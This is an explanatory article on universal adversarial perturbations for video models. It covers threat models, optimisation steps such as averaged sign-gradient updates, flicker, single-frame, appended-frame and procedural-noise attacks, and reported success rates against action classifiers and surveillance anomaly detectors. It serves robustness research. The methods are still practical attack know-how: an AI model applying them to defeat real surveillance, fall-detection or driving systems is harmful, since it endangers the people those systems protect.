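# Universal adversarial perturbations for video

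## What is a universal perturbation for video, and what does the attacker need to know?

A universal adversarial perturbation for video is a short sequence of faint noise frames that makes a machine-learning model give the wrong output for almost any video an attacker adds it to. The attacker computes the noise once, in advance, and reuses it unchanged. An ordinary adversarial perturbation is made for one video, so the attacker has to compute a new one for each video. Researchers study universal perturbations mainly to find out how robust video models are, since these models already detect falls in care homes, flag violence in surveillance footage and track pedestrians for self-driving cars.

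### From one video to almost all of them

The simplest target is a video classifier, which takes a clip (a block of consecutive frames) and scores every label on a fixed list, such as "bowling" or "applying lipstick". Its prediction is the label with the highest score. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2018) attacked C3D, a widely used classifier that takes 16 frames at a time. Each frame is 112 by 112 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so one clip is 602,112 numbers between 0 and 255. On a live stream, the classifier slides its 16-frame window along the footage and scores the clip at each position.

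Suppose an attacker has one clip and full knowledge of the network. The network's gradient shows which way to change each of the clip's 602,112 numbers to lower the correct label's score. The attacker changes them all a little, recomputes the gradient, and repeats this until the prediction changes, keeping every value within a limit ε of its original. The attack is untargeted if any wrong label counts as success, and targeted if it has to produce a particular one.

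In the universal case the perturbation stays fixed and the video varies. Let g be the classifier, V a video, and δ a block of N noise frames with the same height, width and colour channels as the video. If V also has N frames, δ is universal when

Pr [ g(V + δ) ≠ g(V) ] ≥ 1 − η, with |δ| ≤ ε at every colour value of every pixel.

The probability is taken over the videos the attacker expects to encounter, and η is the share of failures the attacker will tolerate. There is no agreed value of η, so perturbations that fool barely half of the test videos are also called "universal".

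A common limit is ε = 10/255, written as a fraction because software often rescales pixel values to lie between 0 and 1. For a C3D clip of 16 frames, δ is a list of 602,112 numbers, each between −10 and +10 on the 0–255 scale, or up to about 4 percent of the range in either direction. A colour value of 120 ends up between 110 and 130. A value of 250 can rise only to 255, the top of the scale.

The budget of 10 came from work on images, and *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation* (2026) still uses it, "following prior works". *Breaking Temporal Consistency* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2023) allows 16/255, so its success rates are not directly comparable with results at 10/255. According to *Just One Moment* (2020), a universal perturbation takes more iterations and a larger ε than one made for a single video.

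A universal perturbation can be designed to work on only a narrow set of videos. Li and colleagues wanted theirs to disrupt recognition of one chosen action without affecting recognition of the others, because a system that suddenly mislabels everything attracts attention. *Delving into the Temporal Challenges of Unified Video Protection* (2026) uses universal perturbations for defence, with one per identity meant to protect videos against unwanted customisation by generative models.

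Universal perturbations were demonstrated on photographs before they were used on video. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that a single noise image with a budget of 10 out of 255 changed the predicted label of 78 to 94 percent of validation photographs, depending on which of six image classifiers they attacked. Perturbing a new photograph only required adding the noise image to it. Newer training methods have not removed the weakness. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, tested universal perturbations on one conventionally trained image model and seven that had learned without labels. The most robust model lost 38 percent of its accuracy, and the least robust lost 50 percent.

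### Access to the model, access to data, cost per video

Claims that an attack is "practical" or "black-box" often fail to distinguish three things that vary independently: what the attacker knows about the victim model, what data the attacker has, and how much work each new video takes. Li and colleagues' perturbation takes almost no work to apply, so it suits live video, but they assumed that the attacker knows the victim's network and has its training dataset.

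In the white-box setting, the attacker has full access to the model and can compute gradients directly. With query access, the attacker can only submit videos and see the outputs. The targeted attack in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2019) used the top label and its probability, and succeeded more than 93 percent of the time with an average of roughly 34,000 to 84,000 queries. Untargeted attacks need fewer queries. In a comparison in *FeatureFool* (Tang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), three of four rival methods averaged between about 350 and 6,500. *Generating Hard-Label Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Video Recognition Models* (2026) addresses the hard-label form of query access, in which the attacker gets the label but no probability.

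In the remaining case, the attacker has no contact with the victim model, computes the perturbation on a surrogate model that is open to full inspection, and hopes that it transfers to the victim. *Temporal Consistency Constrained Transferable Adversarial Attacks with Background Mixup for Action Recognition* (2025) gives the usual reason, which is that a deployed model's parameters and architecture are often unavailable. In *Universal 3-Dimensional Perturbations for Black-Box Attacks on Video Recognition Systems*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2021) took any public video network as the surrogate and by default sent no queries, though adding some improved their success rate slightly. Both their attack and that of Jiang and colleagues are called "black-box", so an attacker described this way may send the victim model nothing or tens of thousands of videos.

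Attacks also differ in the data they require. An attacker may have the victim's own videos or may use proxy data, which is public material that resembles them. Xie and colleagues used labelled public videos, which need not belong to the victim's training set. In their main experiments, Kim and colleagues used no video, only photographs from ImageNet (ten from each of its thousand classes) and a classifier for still images. A strictly data-free method uses no natural images at all. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (Lee, Song and Son, 2025) presents one such method for image models.

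Each new video takes the most computation when the attacker has to run an optimisation for it, as Jiang and colleagues do. It takes only a single forward pass if the attacker has trained a generator, a second network that takes in a video and outputs noise to suit it. *CAVALRY-V* (2025) uses a trained generator against models that answer questions about video. With a universal perturbation, the attacker only has to add the same noise to each new video. A method that uses a generator can still be universal, as in the work of Li and colleagues, who used theirs beforehand to produce a perturbation that then stayed fixed. Universal perturbations require the computation in advance, and *Just One Moment* points out that each iteration of this preparation needs gradients from every video in the attacker's collection.

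| Attack | Access to the victim model | Data | Work per new video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Full | The victim's training set | Addition |
| Jiang and colleagues | Queries (top label and its probability) | The video under attack | Optimisation by repeated queries |
| Xie and colleagues | None by default; public video network as surrogate | Labelled public videos | Addition |
| Kim and colleagues | None; image classifier as surrogate | Public photographs | Addition |

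The phrase "works without the victim's data" refers to the data column of the table, and it nearly always means that the attacker uses proxy data. It fits both of the last two rows, though neither is strictly data-free. Even proxy data can be closer to the victim's than the phrase suggests. *From Pretrain to Pain* (2025) objects that most transfer attacks on video make strong assumptions about the victim's task and training distribution: in action recognition, the attacker often knows the dataset, such as Kinetics-400, and the list of labels, and trains the surrogate to match. The objection seems fair, because an attacker whose surrogate learned from the same public dataset knows a good deal about the victim, even without access to the victim's files.

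### What video adds to the problem

Unlike an image perturbation, a video perturbation can change from frame to frame. Many video classifiers detect patterns across neighbouring frames as well as within them, and changing the noise over time gives the attacker an extra way to disturb the patterns across frames. But Li and colleagues were surprised to find that in many cases one noise image repeated on every frame was enough.

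The noise frames have an order, which makes them hard to align with the classifier's input. Even an attacker who knows that the classifier reads 16 frames at a time cannot predict where in a live stream each window will begin. If a window begins at the sixth noise frame, the model receives noise frames 6 to 16 followed by 1 to 5, and an ordinary perturbation is not optimised for that order.

Videos also differ in length, so attackers usually repeat an N-frame perturbation until it covers all T frames of the video. Kim and colleagues made 32 noise frames and tested them on 64-frame clips, so each clip contained the perturbation twice. In the formula above, δ then stands for the repeated sequence.

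Video-language models, a newer kind of system that passes video frames to a large language model and answers in text, usually read only a small, evenly spaced sample of frames to save computation, as Tang and colleagues describe. If an attacker puts noise on only a few chosen frames, the model may sample none of them, which is a reason to put noise on every frame. Even then, sampling can disrupt the order of the noise frames. If a model takes every eighth frame of a video that carries a repeating 16-frame perturbation, it receives noise frames 1, 9, 1, 9 and so on, and the other fourteen have no effect.

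The last complication is compression. Uncompressed high-definition video at 30 frames a second takes about 1.5 billion bits per second, so almost every video passes through a codec, a pair of programs that compress it (the encoder) and rebuild it (the decoder). Because neighbouring frames are similar, the encoder estimates how things have moved since a frame it has already processed, uses that to predict the current frame, and stores only the motion and the residual, which is the prediction error. It then rounds these quantities, which permanently loses information. Traditional codecs such as H.264 and H.265 follow rules written by engineers, while learned codecs use neural networks for the same tasks.

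Codecs divide video into runs of frames called groups of pictures (GOPs). The first frame in each is an I frame, which the encoder compresses on its own so that a viewer can join the stream there. A P frame holds a prediction from earlier frames plus its residual. A B frame draws on both earlier and later frames and generally compresses best. The encoder has to process the later frame first, so frames can be coded in a different order from the one in which they are displayed.

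This makes the attack harder, because rounding tends to erase faint noise. *RoVISQ* (Chang, Javaheripi and colleagues, 2022) reports that compression mostly eliminated the effect of earlier attacks on video classifiers. The attacker can't avoid the codec by editing the compressed file either, because the noise has to be added to the pixels before the encoder compresses them or the model reads them.

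### How researchers measure success

The main measure is the attack success rate, the share of test videos on which the attack achieves its aim. Papers compute it differently. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues count every image whose predicted label changes, even if the original prediction was wrong. Tang and colleagues first discard the videos that the victim model already misclassifies. Kim and colleagues define success as the rate at which the model mislabels perturbed videos and do not mention discarding any.

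That omission could matter a great deal. The study's six Kinetics-400 classifiers average 71.4 percent accuracy on clean video, so if the count includes every video, a perturbation of all zeros would have a 28.6 percent success rate. The count may exclude videos the classifier already gets wrong. On another dataset, UCF-101, one weak perturbation scores 5.5 percent against a classifier whose error on clean video is 6.4 percent, which would be odd if existing errors counted as successes. But the test used only part of the dataset, and that part may have been easier.

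A single rate per clip also doesn't show when the attack starts working. For video object segmentation models, which outline an object throughout a video, *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation* adds "latency", the relative position of the first frame on which the outline collapses, and "coverage", the share of frames on which it collapses.

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures how closely two versions of a video match, in decibels. It equals 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE), where MSE is the average squared difference between corresponding pixel values, so a higher PSNR means a closer match. A perturbation within the 10/255 budget changes each value by at most 10, so MSE is at most 100 and PSNR is at least 28.1 dB. At 16/255, the minimum is 24.0 dB. Tang and colleagues use a high PSNR to show that their noise is faint, whereas Chang and colleagues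 use a drop in the PSNR of decoded video to show how much damage an attack on the codec has done.

Bits per pixel is the number of bits of compressed data divided by the number of pixels. Raw colour video uses 24 bits per pixel. At 0.1 bits per pixel, a frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels needs about 26 kilobytes. Neither this figure nor PSNR means much alone, because a codec can nearly always improve quality by using more data. The learned codecs that Chang and colleagues attacked are trained to minimise R + λD, where R is the number of bits, D is the distortion, and λ sets the weight of distortion relative to bits. An attack can therefore worsen the picture at the same data rate, increase the data needed for the same picture, or do some of each.

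## How is one perturbation optimised to work on videos it has never seen?

To fool a model on most videos with one perturbation, δ, an attacker computes it on many videos at once. This is like ordinary neural network training, except that the network stays fixed and the attacker adjusts δ to make the network's average error as large as possible. In the basic version, the attacker has white-box access to the victim model. To check whether δ works on new videos, the attacker tests it on a second set that was not used to compute it.

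### The averaged loss

Suppose the attacker has K training videos V₁ to V_K, with correct labels y₁ to y_K. The loss J(V, y) measures how badly the classifier does on video V. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the correct label, which rises as that probability falls. The attacker looks for the δ that maximises

(1/K) · [ J(V₁ + δ, y₁) + … + J(V_K + δ, y_K) ], with |δ| ≤ ε as before.

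With K = 1 this is the ordinary attack on a single video. With many videos, the search runs as follows:

1. Set every value in δ to zero.
2. Add δ to each training video and compute the gradient of that video's loss for every value in δ.
3. Average the K gradients, value by value.
4. Raise each value in δ by a small fixed step if its average gradient is positive, and lower it by the same step if the average is negative.
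5. Clip δ, which means resetting anything above ε to ε and anything below −ε to −ε.
6. Go back to step 2, and stop after a set number of iterations.
7. Add the finished δ to the held-out videos and count how many the classifier gets wrong.

The update uses only the sign of the average gradient, not its size. The budget limits each value separately, so changing a value less where the gradient is weak would not allow larger changes elsewhere. *Just One Moment* sets the step to ε divided by the number of iterations. With ε = 32 and 100 iterations, each step is 0.32, and a value reaches its limit only if the average gradient has the same sign in all 100 iterations.

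The held-out test is essential because δ can overfit. It has hundreds of thousands of adjustable values but only a few hundred training videos, so it may work only because of peculiarities in those videos.

The original method for images, by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, processes training images one at a time instead of averaging over them. As the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes it, the method pushes each image to its decision boundary, where the predicted label changes, then adds that push to a running total and shrinks the total back to the perturbation budget. They used 10,000 training images, about ten per class, but according to the survey around 2,000 are enough to fool a classifier on at least half of all images.

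### A toy example with three videos

In this simplified example, each video has only four values. For each of three videos, A, B and C, the correct label scores 40 points more than the highest-scoring wrong label, and the attack works once that lead is gone. The table shows how many points the lead falls when the attacker raises a value by 1. Where the number is negative, the attacker has to lower the value instead.

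| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Value 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video A | +2 | −2 | +3 | −1 |
| Video B | +2 | −2 | −1 | +3 |
| Video C | +2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Average of A and B | +2 | −2 | +1 | +1 |
| Average of A, B and C | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

An attacker targeting only video A follows the signs in its row and uses the noise (+ε, −ε, +ε, −ε). The lead falls by 2 + 2 + 3 + 1 = 8 points per unit of ε, so ε = 5 is enough. The same noise doesn't change the lead in video B, because the four effects there (+2, +2, −1 and −3) add up to zero.

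If the attacker averages the gradients of A and B, the signs become (+, −, +, +). The lead falls by 6 points per unit in both videos, and ε = 7 defeats both. But on video C, which the attacker did not use, the effects again add up to zero. The gradients of the two training videos had the same sign for values 1 and 2, but for values 3 and 4 the sign of the average depended only on which video happened to have the stronger gradient.

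Averaging over all three videos cancels their disagreements on values 3 and 4, so the noise becomes (+ε, −ε, 0, 0). Each video's lead falls by 4 points per unit of ε, so the attacker needs ε = 10, twice what an attack tailored to one video needs. But the same noise works on any new video that shares the first two gradients, whatever its last two are.

Training on more videos also helps the perturbation work on unseen ones, because averaging the gradients shrinks the part peculiar to each video but not the part they all share. If the peculiar parts are independent of one another, their average shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of videos, so a hundred times as many videos reduce it to a tenth.

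In real networks, the average gradient is rarely exactly zero, and because the update uses only the sign, even a tiny average produces a full step. The gradients also change as δ grows. A value on which the videos disagree therefore tends to move up in some iterations and down in others, while a value on which they agree keeps moving the same way. This is one reason to expect a universal attack to need more iterations. Experiments show that real videos do share a direction, which the arithmetic alone does not guarantee.

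The basic procedure can change every pixel of every frame. Three research groups have tested how much of the effect remains when the noise is limited to a much simpler form or to a few frames. They attacked convolutional networks designed between about 2014 and 2019, so their success rates apply to classifiers of that period.

### Flickering: one colour offset per frame

Pony, Naeh and Mannor, in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks* (2021), limited the attacker to shifting the overall colour of each frame. Every pixel in a frame receives the same three offsets, one each for red, green and blue, and the offsets change from frame to frame. They mainly attacked I3D, a classifier made by extending an image network's filters through time. Its input here is 90 frames of 224 by 224 pixels, so the flicker has 270 values, compared with about 13.5 million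 for an unrestricted perturbation.

The attack minimises the average loss over the training videos plus two penalties. One penalty grows with the size of the offsets, and the other grows with how abruptly they change between frames, since people notice abrupt changes more. The loss itself compares p, the probability of the correct label, with q, the probability of the likeliest wrong one. With a margin m and s = p − q + m, it is

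0 if s < 0, s²/m if s lies between 0 and m, and s if s > m.

A video therefore stops contributing to the loss once the wrong label leads by m. The optimisation then works on the videos that have not reached that margin and on making the flicker fainter. For the universal version, Pony and colleagues updated the flicker using batches of eight videos, which avoids computing gradients for the whole collection at every step.

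The experiments used Kinetics-400, a dataset of about 275,000 clips of 400 human actions, and excluded videos that the classifier already got wrong. Flicker tailored to single videos fooled I3D every time, with an average offset of 1.0 percent of the full colour range. Separate perturbations for 100 of the action classes fooled I3D on an average of 90.2 percent of the videos in their class, but the average offset rose to 13.0 percent. One universal flicker for all classes, computed on roughly 20,000 videos and tested on 5,000 others, fooled I3D 93.0 percent of the time with an average offset of 15.5 percent, or about 40 on the 0–255 scale. Most of the increase in offset therefore came from generalising from a single video to a class, rather than from one class to all 400.

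These offsets are so large that any strong flicker might confuse the classifier. Pony and colleagues tested this with random flicker, setting each offset to either the highest or the lowest value in the optimised version.

| Largest offset allowed, share of colour range | Optimised flicker, success on I3D | Random flicker, success on I3D |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26.2% | 12.2% |
| 10% | 58.4% | 23.6% |
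| 15% | 78.1% | 34.2% |
| 20% | 93.0% | 48.0% |

Optimisation roughly doubles the success rate, so the pattern clearly matters, but random flicker of the same strength still achieves about half of the headline 93 percent. At a strength of 5 percent, which is about 13 out of 255 and already above the usual budget of 10, even the optimised flicker fails on nearly three in four videos.

The 93 percent also depends on the first offset falling on the first frame the classifier reads. To remove this dependence, Pony and colleagues started the flicker at a random point for each video and each training iteration, wrapping round at the end. The resulting perturbation needs no synchronisation with the video and fooled I3D on 83.1 percent of videos, with a somewhat larger average offset of 18.0 percent.

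At the 20 percent limit, the flicker succeeded on 90.3, 77.1 and 79.0 percent of videos against R3D, MC3 and R(2+1)D respectively, three smaller classifiers that take 16 frames. A flicker computed on one of the three and tested on another succeeded on 55.8 to 74.6 percent of videos. These rates are only 12 to 17 points higher than those of the best random flicker against the same classifier, even though all three networks have the same basic 18-layer design and were trained on the same dataset.

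Because of this restriction, the flicker doesn't depend on the video's resolution, and ordinary lighting can produce it. Pony and colleagues showed this with a coloured LED bulb in a room where a camera fed a live classifier, though they present these trials as example videos and give no success rate. They concede that people can see the universal, unsynchronised pattern, and suggest that the attack matters mainly where nobody is watching or where a viewer would not suspect flickering.

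### Noise on a single frame

*Just One Moment*, by Hwang and colleagues, adds noise to only one frame of a 32-frame clip, but the noise can change every pixel in that frame. It attacks three classifiers trained on Kinetics-400: SlowFast, ir-CSN and a version of I3D.

Hwang and colleagues first attacked each frame position separately, with noise tailored to each video, and found that the position mattered a great deal. I3D was most vulnerable at every fourth frame from 3 to 31, and SlowFast at every fourth frame from 1 to 29. The networks' designs explain the pattern. The first layer of I3D reads five frames at a time, but its weights for the fifth frame average 0.10 in magnitude, against 0.01 to 0.03 for the other four. The layer moves two frames at a time, and the next layer keeps only every second result, so a heavily weighted frame recurs every four frames. SlowFast has one pathway that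 reads all the frames and another that reads every fourth, and the vulnerable frames are those that both pathways read. ir-CSN treats all frames alike in its early layers and was vulnerable everywhere, with a success rate of at least 75.4 percent at every position when ε = 16.

Noise tailored to one video and placed on its most vulnerable frame fooled the three models on 91 to 99 percent of videos at ε = 8, after 30 iterations. The universal version used a larger ε, between 32 and 64, and 100 iterations. The study does not report universal results at smaller budgets, so the exact loss in effectiveness from using one perturbation for every video is unknown, but its direction agrees with the toy example. With 1,500 training videos, the universal version's 100 iterations require 150,000 gradients, compared with 30 for one tailored attack.

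*Just One Moment* optimised perturbations on 100 to 1,500 training videos and tested each on 1,000 other videos. The attack success rate generally rose with the number of training videos, and it exceeded 80 percent on all three classifiers with 1,500 videos and ε = 32.

Hwang and colleagues then added up the gradients at all the vulnerable frames in each video, instead of using the gradient at just one, but still placed the finished noise on only one frame. With 500 training videos, this fooled I3D and SlowFast more than 90 percent of the time at every budget tested. At ε = 48 and 64, 200 videos were enough. A plausible reason is that each video now supplies eight related gradients to the average instead of one, which works somewhat like having more training videos.

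Because the vulnerable frames are regularly spaced, the attacker also doesn't need to synchronise the noise with the classifier's clip. Any four consecutive frames include a vulnerable one, wherever the clip begins, so the attacker can put the noise on four frames out of every 32. With 1,000 training videos, this fooled I3D and SlowFast more than 70 percent of the time in every case. Unlike the flickering attack, it requires no training on shifted starting points. But the attacker must know that the target model's vulnerable frames recur every four frames, and ir-CSN has no such pattern.

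Fifteen people compared original and attacked videos, with ε from 2 to 16. Most noticed the stronger noise when they saw the attacked frame as a still image (13 and 14 of the 15 in two examples at ε = 16). In the moving video, they reported a difference less often than for pairs of identical videos. They easily detected flickering, which the study included for comparison. This is good evidence that people overlook a single noisy frame, but only for noise tailored to each video. The universal perturbations use an ε two to four times the largest in the viewing test, and some put noise on four frames instead of one.

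The restriction therefore makes the perturbation brief. At ε = 32, noise on one frame in 32 changes the clip's colour values by at most 1 on average, a tenth of the change allowed by a limit of 10 on every frame. However, the noise on each perturbed frame is far stronger, and the attacker has to know which frames the victim model relies on.

An attacker can also restrict the noise to a few pixels. Li and Wang reduced the accuracy of a 3D-ResNet classifier to 5 percent or less by changing 1 percent of the pixels (*Universal Sparse Adversarial Attack on Video Recognition Models*). Sparse attacks generally make larger, visible changes to the pixels they select.

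### Appended frames that carry the noise

*Appending Adversarial Frames for Universal Video Attack* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2019) adds a few dummy frames to each video, such as a black screen with the words "thanks for watching", and puts the noise only on those. Without the noise, the dummy frames hardly affect the classifier's accuracy. The objective again adds up the loss over many videos, but it penalises large noise instead of setting a hard limit.

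The toy example gives a reason to expect this to work. Noise on the original frames is added to different content in every video, so the gradients partly cancel. The appended frames are the same in every video, so the gradients there should agree more. Chen and colleagues illustrate this explanation with a schematic drawing but did not measure how well the gradients agree.

The experiments tested six classifiers on UCF-101, which has 13,320 videos of 101 actions, and on HMDB-51, which has 6,849 clips of 51 actions. The table gives the UCF-101 results. Success rates count only videos that the classifier classified correctly before the attack. In the last column, the attack had no access to the victim model.

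| Victim model | Accuracy on clean video | Universal noise on original frames | Universal noise on appended frames | Appended noise made for one video, victim model unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D-Inception | 94.9% | 2.6% | 69.3% | 2.0% |
| ResNet3D | 83.7% | 45.2% | 96.6% | 6.4% |
| P3D | 58.8% | 20.7% | 98.4% | 59.0% |
| I3D-ResNet | 57.7% | 95.4% | 98.1% | 39.5% |
| C3D | 50.9% | 97.9% | 98.1% | 20.8% |
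| CNN+LSTM | 34.5% | 18.1% | 47.1% | 77.6% |

Appending frames improved the universal attack on all six models, in some cases by a large margin. Results on HMDB-51 were more mixed. ResNet3D and P3D again became much easier to fool, but the attack's success rate fell from 69.6 to 45.7 percent on CNN+LSTM and stayed near 2 percent on I3D-Inception.

However, the comparison is uneven because, on five of the six UCF-101 models, the appended noise was 1.6 to 3.7 times as large per frame as the noise on the original frames. Several of the attacked models were also poor classifiers before the attack, so the table provides little evidence of how well-trained versions would fare.

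It is also doubtful that these results are on unseen videos. Chen and colleagues use N for the number of videos on which they compute the universal noise, but when they set the iteration limit, they call N "the number of testing videos". If the two sets were the same, the universal columns show that one perturbation can work on many videos, but not that it generalises to new ones. The flickering and one-frame studies, by contrast, both used separate test videos.

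For the black-box results, Chen and colleagues instead computed noise for one video on five of the classifiers together and then tested it on the sixth. This noise was meant to work across models but was not universal across videos. On UCF-101 it beat noise on the original frames against every unseen model, but its success rates ranged from 2.0 to 77.6 percent. On HMDB-51 they ranged from 0 to 93.5 percent. In eight of the twelve tests, the attack failed on more than 60 percent of videos. Appended frames therefore transfer well between models only relative to a weak baseline, and these tests don't show how well a perturbation universal across both videos and models would work.

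Adding frames helps the attacker because the original content stays intact and viewers have an innocent explanation for the extra frames. The position of those frames makes little difference. In the supplement to the version published in 2021, Chen and colleagues inserted them at six points, from the beginning to near the end, and fooled the models on at least 94.2 percent of videos with tailored noise. But the extra frames have no effect unless they fall within the clip that the classifier reads. They also differ sharply from their neighbours in the network's internal layers, which a defender could check for. Chen and colleagues could hide this difference by adding another penalty, but the success rate fell as they strengthened that penalty. Appending frames also made it harder to force a particular wrong label. Tailored attacks on I3D-Inception with UCF-101 forced the chosen label 27.4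 percent of the time, compared with 84.6 percent when the noise was on the original frames.

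## How can it be made without the victim's videos, or without any video at all?

Researchers computed the flickering and one-frame perturbations using the victim model and up to 20,000 videos from Kinetics-400, the dataset it was trained on. An attacker without those videos can use other public videos, photographs or synthetic patterns, each of which requires less data than the one before. In nearly every case, the attacker still needs a surrogate model to run the optimisation on.

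### Public videos and a surrogate classifier

Xie and colleagues needed 500 public videos and one surrogate classifier to compute their universal 3-dimensional perturbation, or U3D. They used procedural noise, a texture that computer-graphics software generates from a formula. The formula computes every pixel from a few adjustable values, five in one version and three in the other, so they didn't have to adjust each pixel separately.

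The five-parameter version starts from Perlin noise, a function p(x, y, t) that varies smoothly but irregularly with horizontal position x, vertical position y and frame number t. The formula adds up copies of it at finer and finer scales:

N(x, y, t) = Σ p(2^ℓ · x/λx, 2^ℓ · y/λy, 2^ℓ · t/λt), for ℓ = 0, 1, …, Λ.

The wavelengths λx, λy and λt set the coarsest scale in each direction, and Λ sets how many finer copies follow. If λx is 32, the first copy varies over about 32 pixels, the second over 16 and the third over 8. The final noise value is sin(2πφ · N). The sine keeps every value between −1 and 1, and a larger φ breaks the pattern into finer bands. Because time is one of the three directions, the noise changes gradually from frame to frame.

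The three-parameter version uses Gabor noise, whose building block is a striped blob that fades out from its centre:

g(x, y, t) = K · exp(−πσ²(x² + y² + t²)) · cos(2πF(x′ + y′ + t′)).

K sets the blob's strength, σ sets how quickly it fades, and F sets how close together the stripes are. The coordinates x′, y′ and t′ depend on random angles, which give the stripes their direction. The formula sums such blobs, placed at random points in each frame.

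To choose the parameters, Xie and colleagues did not try to raise the surrogate's classification error directly. They looked for noise that changes the features, the numbers a network computes in its inner layers on the way to a label. Their reason was that different networks tend to learn similar intermediate features, so noise that disturbs them in the surrogate has a better chance of disturbing them in the victim. If f_d(V) is the list of features at layer d for video V, the disturbance at that layer is

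D_d = ‖ P(f_d(V)) − P(f_d(V + δ)) ‖,

where the double bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance. P keeps the sign of each feature but raises its size to a power between 0 and 1, which stops a few very large features from dominating. The attack maximises the sum of D_d over all layers, averaged over the public videos and over every frame at which the noise could start. This sum contains no labels, so the method would also work on unlabelled videos.

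The search for good parameters uses particle swarm optimisation, which proceeds by trial and needs no gradients:

1. Pick a number of parameter sets at random. Each set is a "particle".
2. Generate the noise for each particle, check that it stays within ε, and compute its average feature disturbance on the surrogate.
3. Move each particle towards the best set it has found so far and towards the best set any particle has found.
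4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then keep the best set overall.

Such a search is manageable with five parameters but would be hopeless with the 602,112 values of an unrestricted C3D perturbation. Having so few parameters probably also limits overfitting to the 500 videos. Three other gradient-free search methods did slightly worse.

In their main test, Xie and colleagues used C3D as the surrogate, took the public videos from HMDB-51, and set ε to 8. They added the 16-frame perturbation to all of UCF-101 and to UCF Crime, a collection of 1,900 long surveillance videos of events such as accidents and shootings. The victims were action classifiers on UCF-101 and anomaly detectors on UCF Crime.

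| Perturbation | C3D, UCF-101 | C3D, UCF Crime | I3D, UCF-101 | I3D, UCF Crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random noise | 5.3% | 9.1% | 1.7% | 2.4% |
| Procedural noise, random parameters | 43.2% | 52.6% | 40.3% | 51.8% |
| Li and colleagues, full access to C3D | 80.2% | 83.6% | 54.4% | 45.8% |
| Perlin noise, optimised | 82.6% | 92.1% | 80.4% | 87.1% |
| Gabor noise, optimised | 85.4% | 93.4% | 82.9% | 90.2% |

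The C3D victims share the surrogate's architecture, so the I3D columns better show how an attack performs on an unseen model. The success rate of Li and colleagues' perturbation fell by 26 to 38 percentage points from C3D to I3D, while that of the optimised procedural noise fell by no more than 5. These rates probably exclude videos that the classifier already got wrong, since uniform noise scores only 1.7 percent against I3D, which misclassifies about 11 percent of clean UCF-101 videos.

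An attacker who picks parameters at random, without any video or surrogate, fools the victims about half the time (see the row for random parameters), whereas uniform noise with the same limit of 8 hardly works. Much of U3D's strength therefore comes from the smooth, structured form of the noise, and optimising the parameters adds about 40 points to the success rate.

In a separate experiment, Xie and colleagues computed the noise on each of five classifiers (C3D, I3D and three others with quite different designs) and tested it on the other four. The transfer rates ranged from 81 to 97 percent, but they count only videos on which the noise had already fooled the classifier it was computed on. For Gabor noise computed on C3D and tested on I3D, the rate was 87.0 percent. If that noise fools C3D on about 86 percent of videos, as it did in a similar test, it fools both classifiers on about 75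 percent of all videos. Its total success rate on I3D would be higher if it also fools I3D on some videos where it fails on C3D. All five classifiers had been through a final round of training on UCF-101, and the noise was computed from a tenth of the same dataset. The experiment is therefore good evidence of transfer between architectures, but it provides little evidence about how well the attack works without the victim's dataset.

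In a third experiment, Xie and colleagues tested that case with C3D as both surrogate and victim. They computed perturbations on 500 videos from each of the three datasets and tested them on all three. On unseen videos from the same dataset, the success rate was 86 to 96 percent. Switching to videos from another dataset lowered the success rate by 0.8 to 7.2 percentage points. The largest drop came from Perlin noise computed on surveillance footage and tested on HMDB-51's action clips, which look quite different.

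The noise was also hard to see. Students compared pairs of videos and reported a difference in 14 of 386 pairs (3.6 percent) in which one video carried U3D noise. They also reported a difference in 7 of 354 pairs of identical videos, so the true detection rate is lower than 3.6 percent. The same students spotted Li and colleagues' perturbation in 304 of 356 pairs.

### Photographs and an image classifier

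An attacker doesn't need any video, even for the surrogate. Kim and colleagues used ImageNet photographs and an image classifier, with ε = 16. An image classifier processes one picture at a time, so its gradients contain no information about how patterns develop over time. Their method, BTC-UAP (BTC stands for "breaking temporal consistency"), compensates for this by comparing pictures that carry different noise frames.

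The comparison uses cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of features point in the same direction:

Sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

For example, the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. When Kim and colleagues ran frames from UCF-101 through an image classifier, neighbouring frames had very similar features. They designed their noise to reverse that pattern.

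Let x be a photograph, F(x) its features at a chosen layer, and δₙ the nth noise frame. The first of the two losses compares the perturbed photograph with the original:

L_adv = Σ Sim( F(x + ηₖ), F(x + δₙ) ), for k = 1, …, K.

Minimising this loss makes the classifier's features for the perturbed photograph unlike those for the original. Each ηₖ is fresh random noise within the same limit ε, and K is 4, so the perturbation has to move away from four noisy versions of the photograph at once. If it only had to move away from the exact photograph, it might overfit to that picture's details.

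The random noise probably also helps the optimisation start. Every value of δ begins at 0.01 on the 0–255 scale, so the perturbed photograph is at first almost identical to the original. Their similarity is therefore close to its maximum, where the gradient is close to zero. Comparing the perturbed photograph with noisy copies instead gives a usable gradient from the first step.

The second loss compares the photograph carrying one noise frame with the same photograph carrying a nearby one:

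L_temp = Σ Sim( F(x + δₙ), F(x + δₙ₊ⱼ) ), for j = −2, −1, 1, 2.

The photograph effectively becomes a video of a still scene in which only the noise changes. Minimising this loss makes the features of neighbouring frames differ, as if each frame showed a different picture. The attack minimises the unweighted sum of the two losses.

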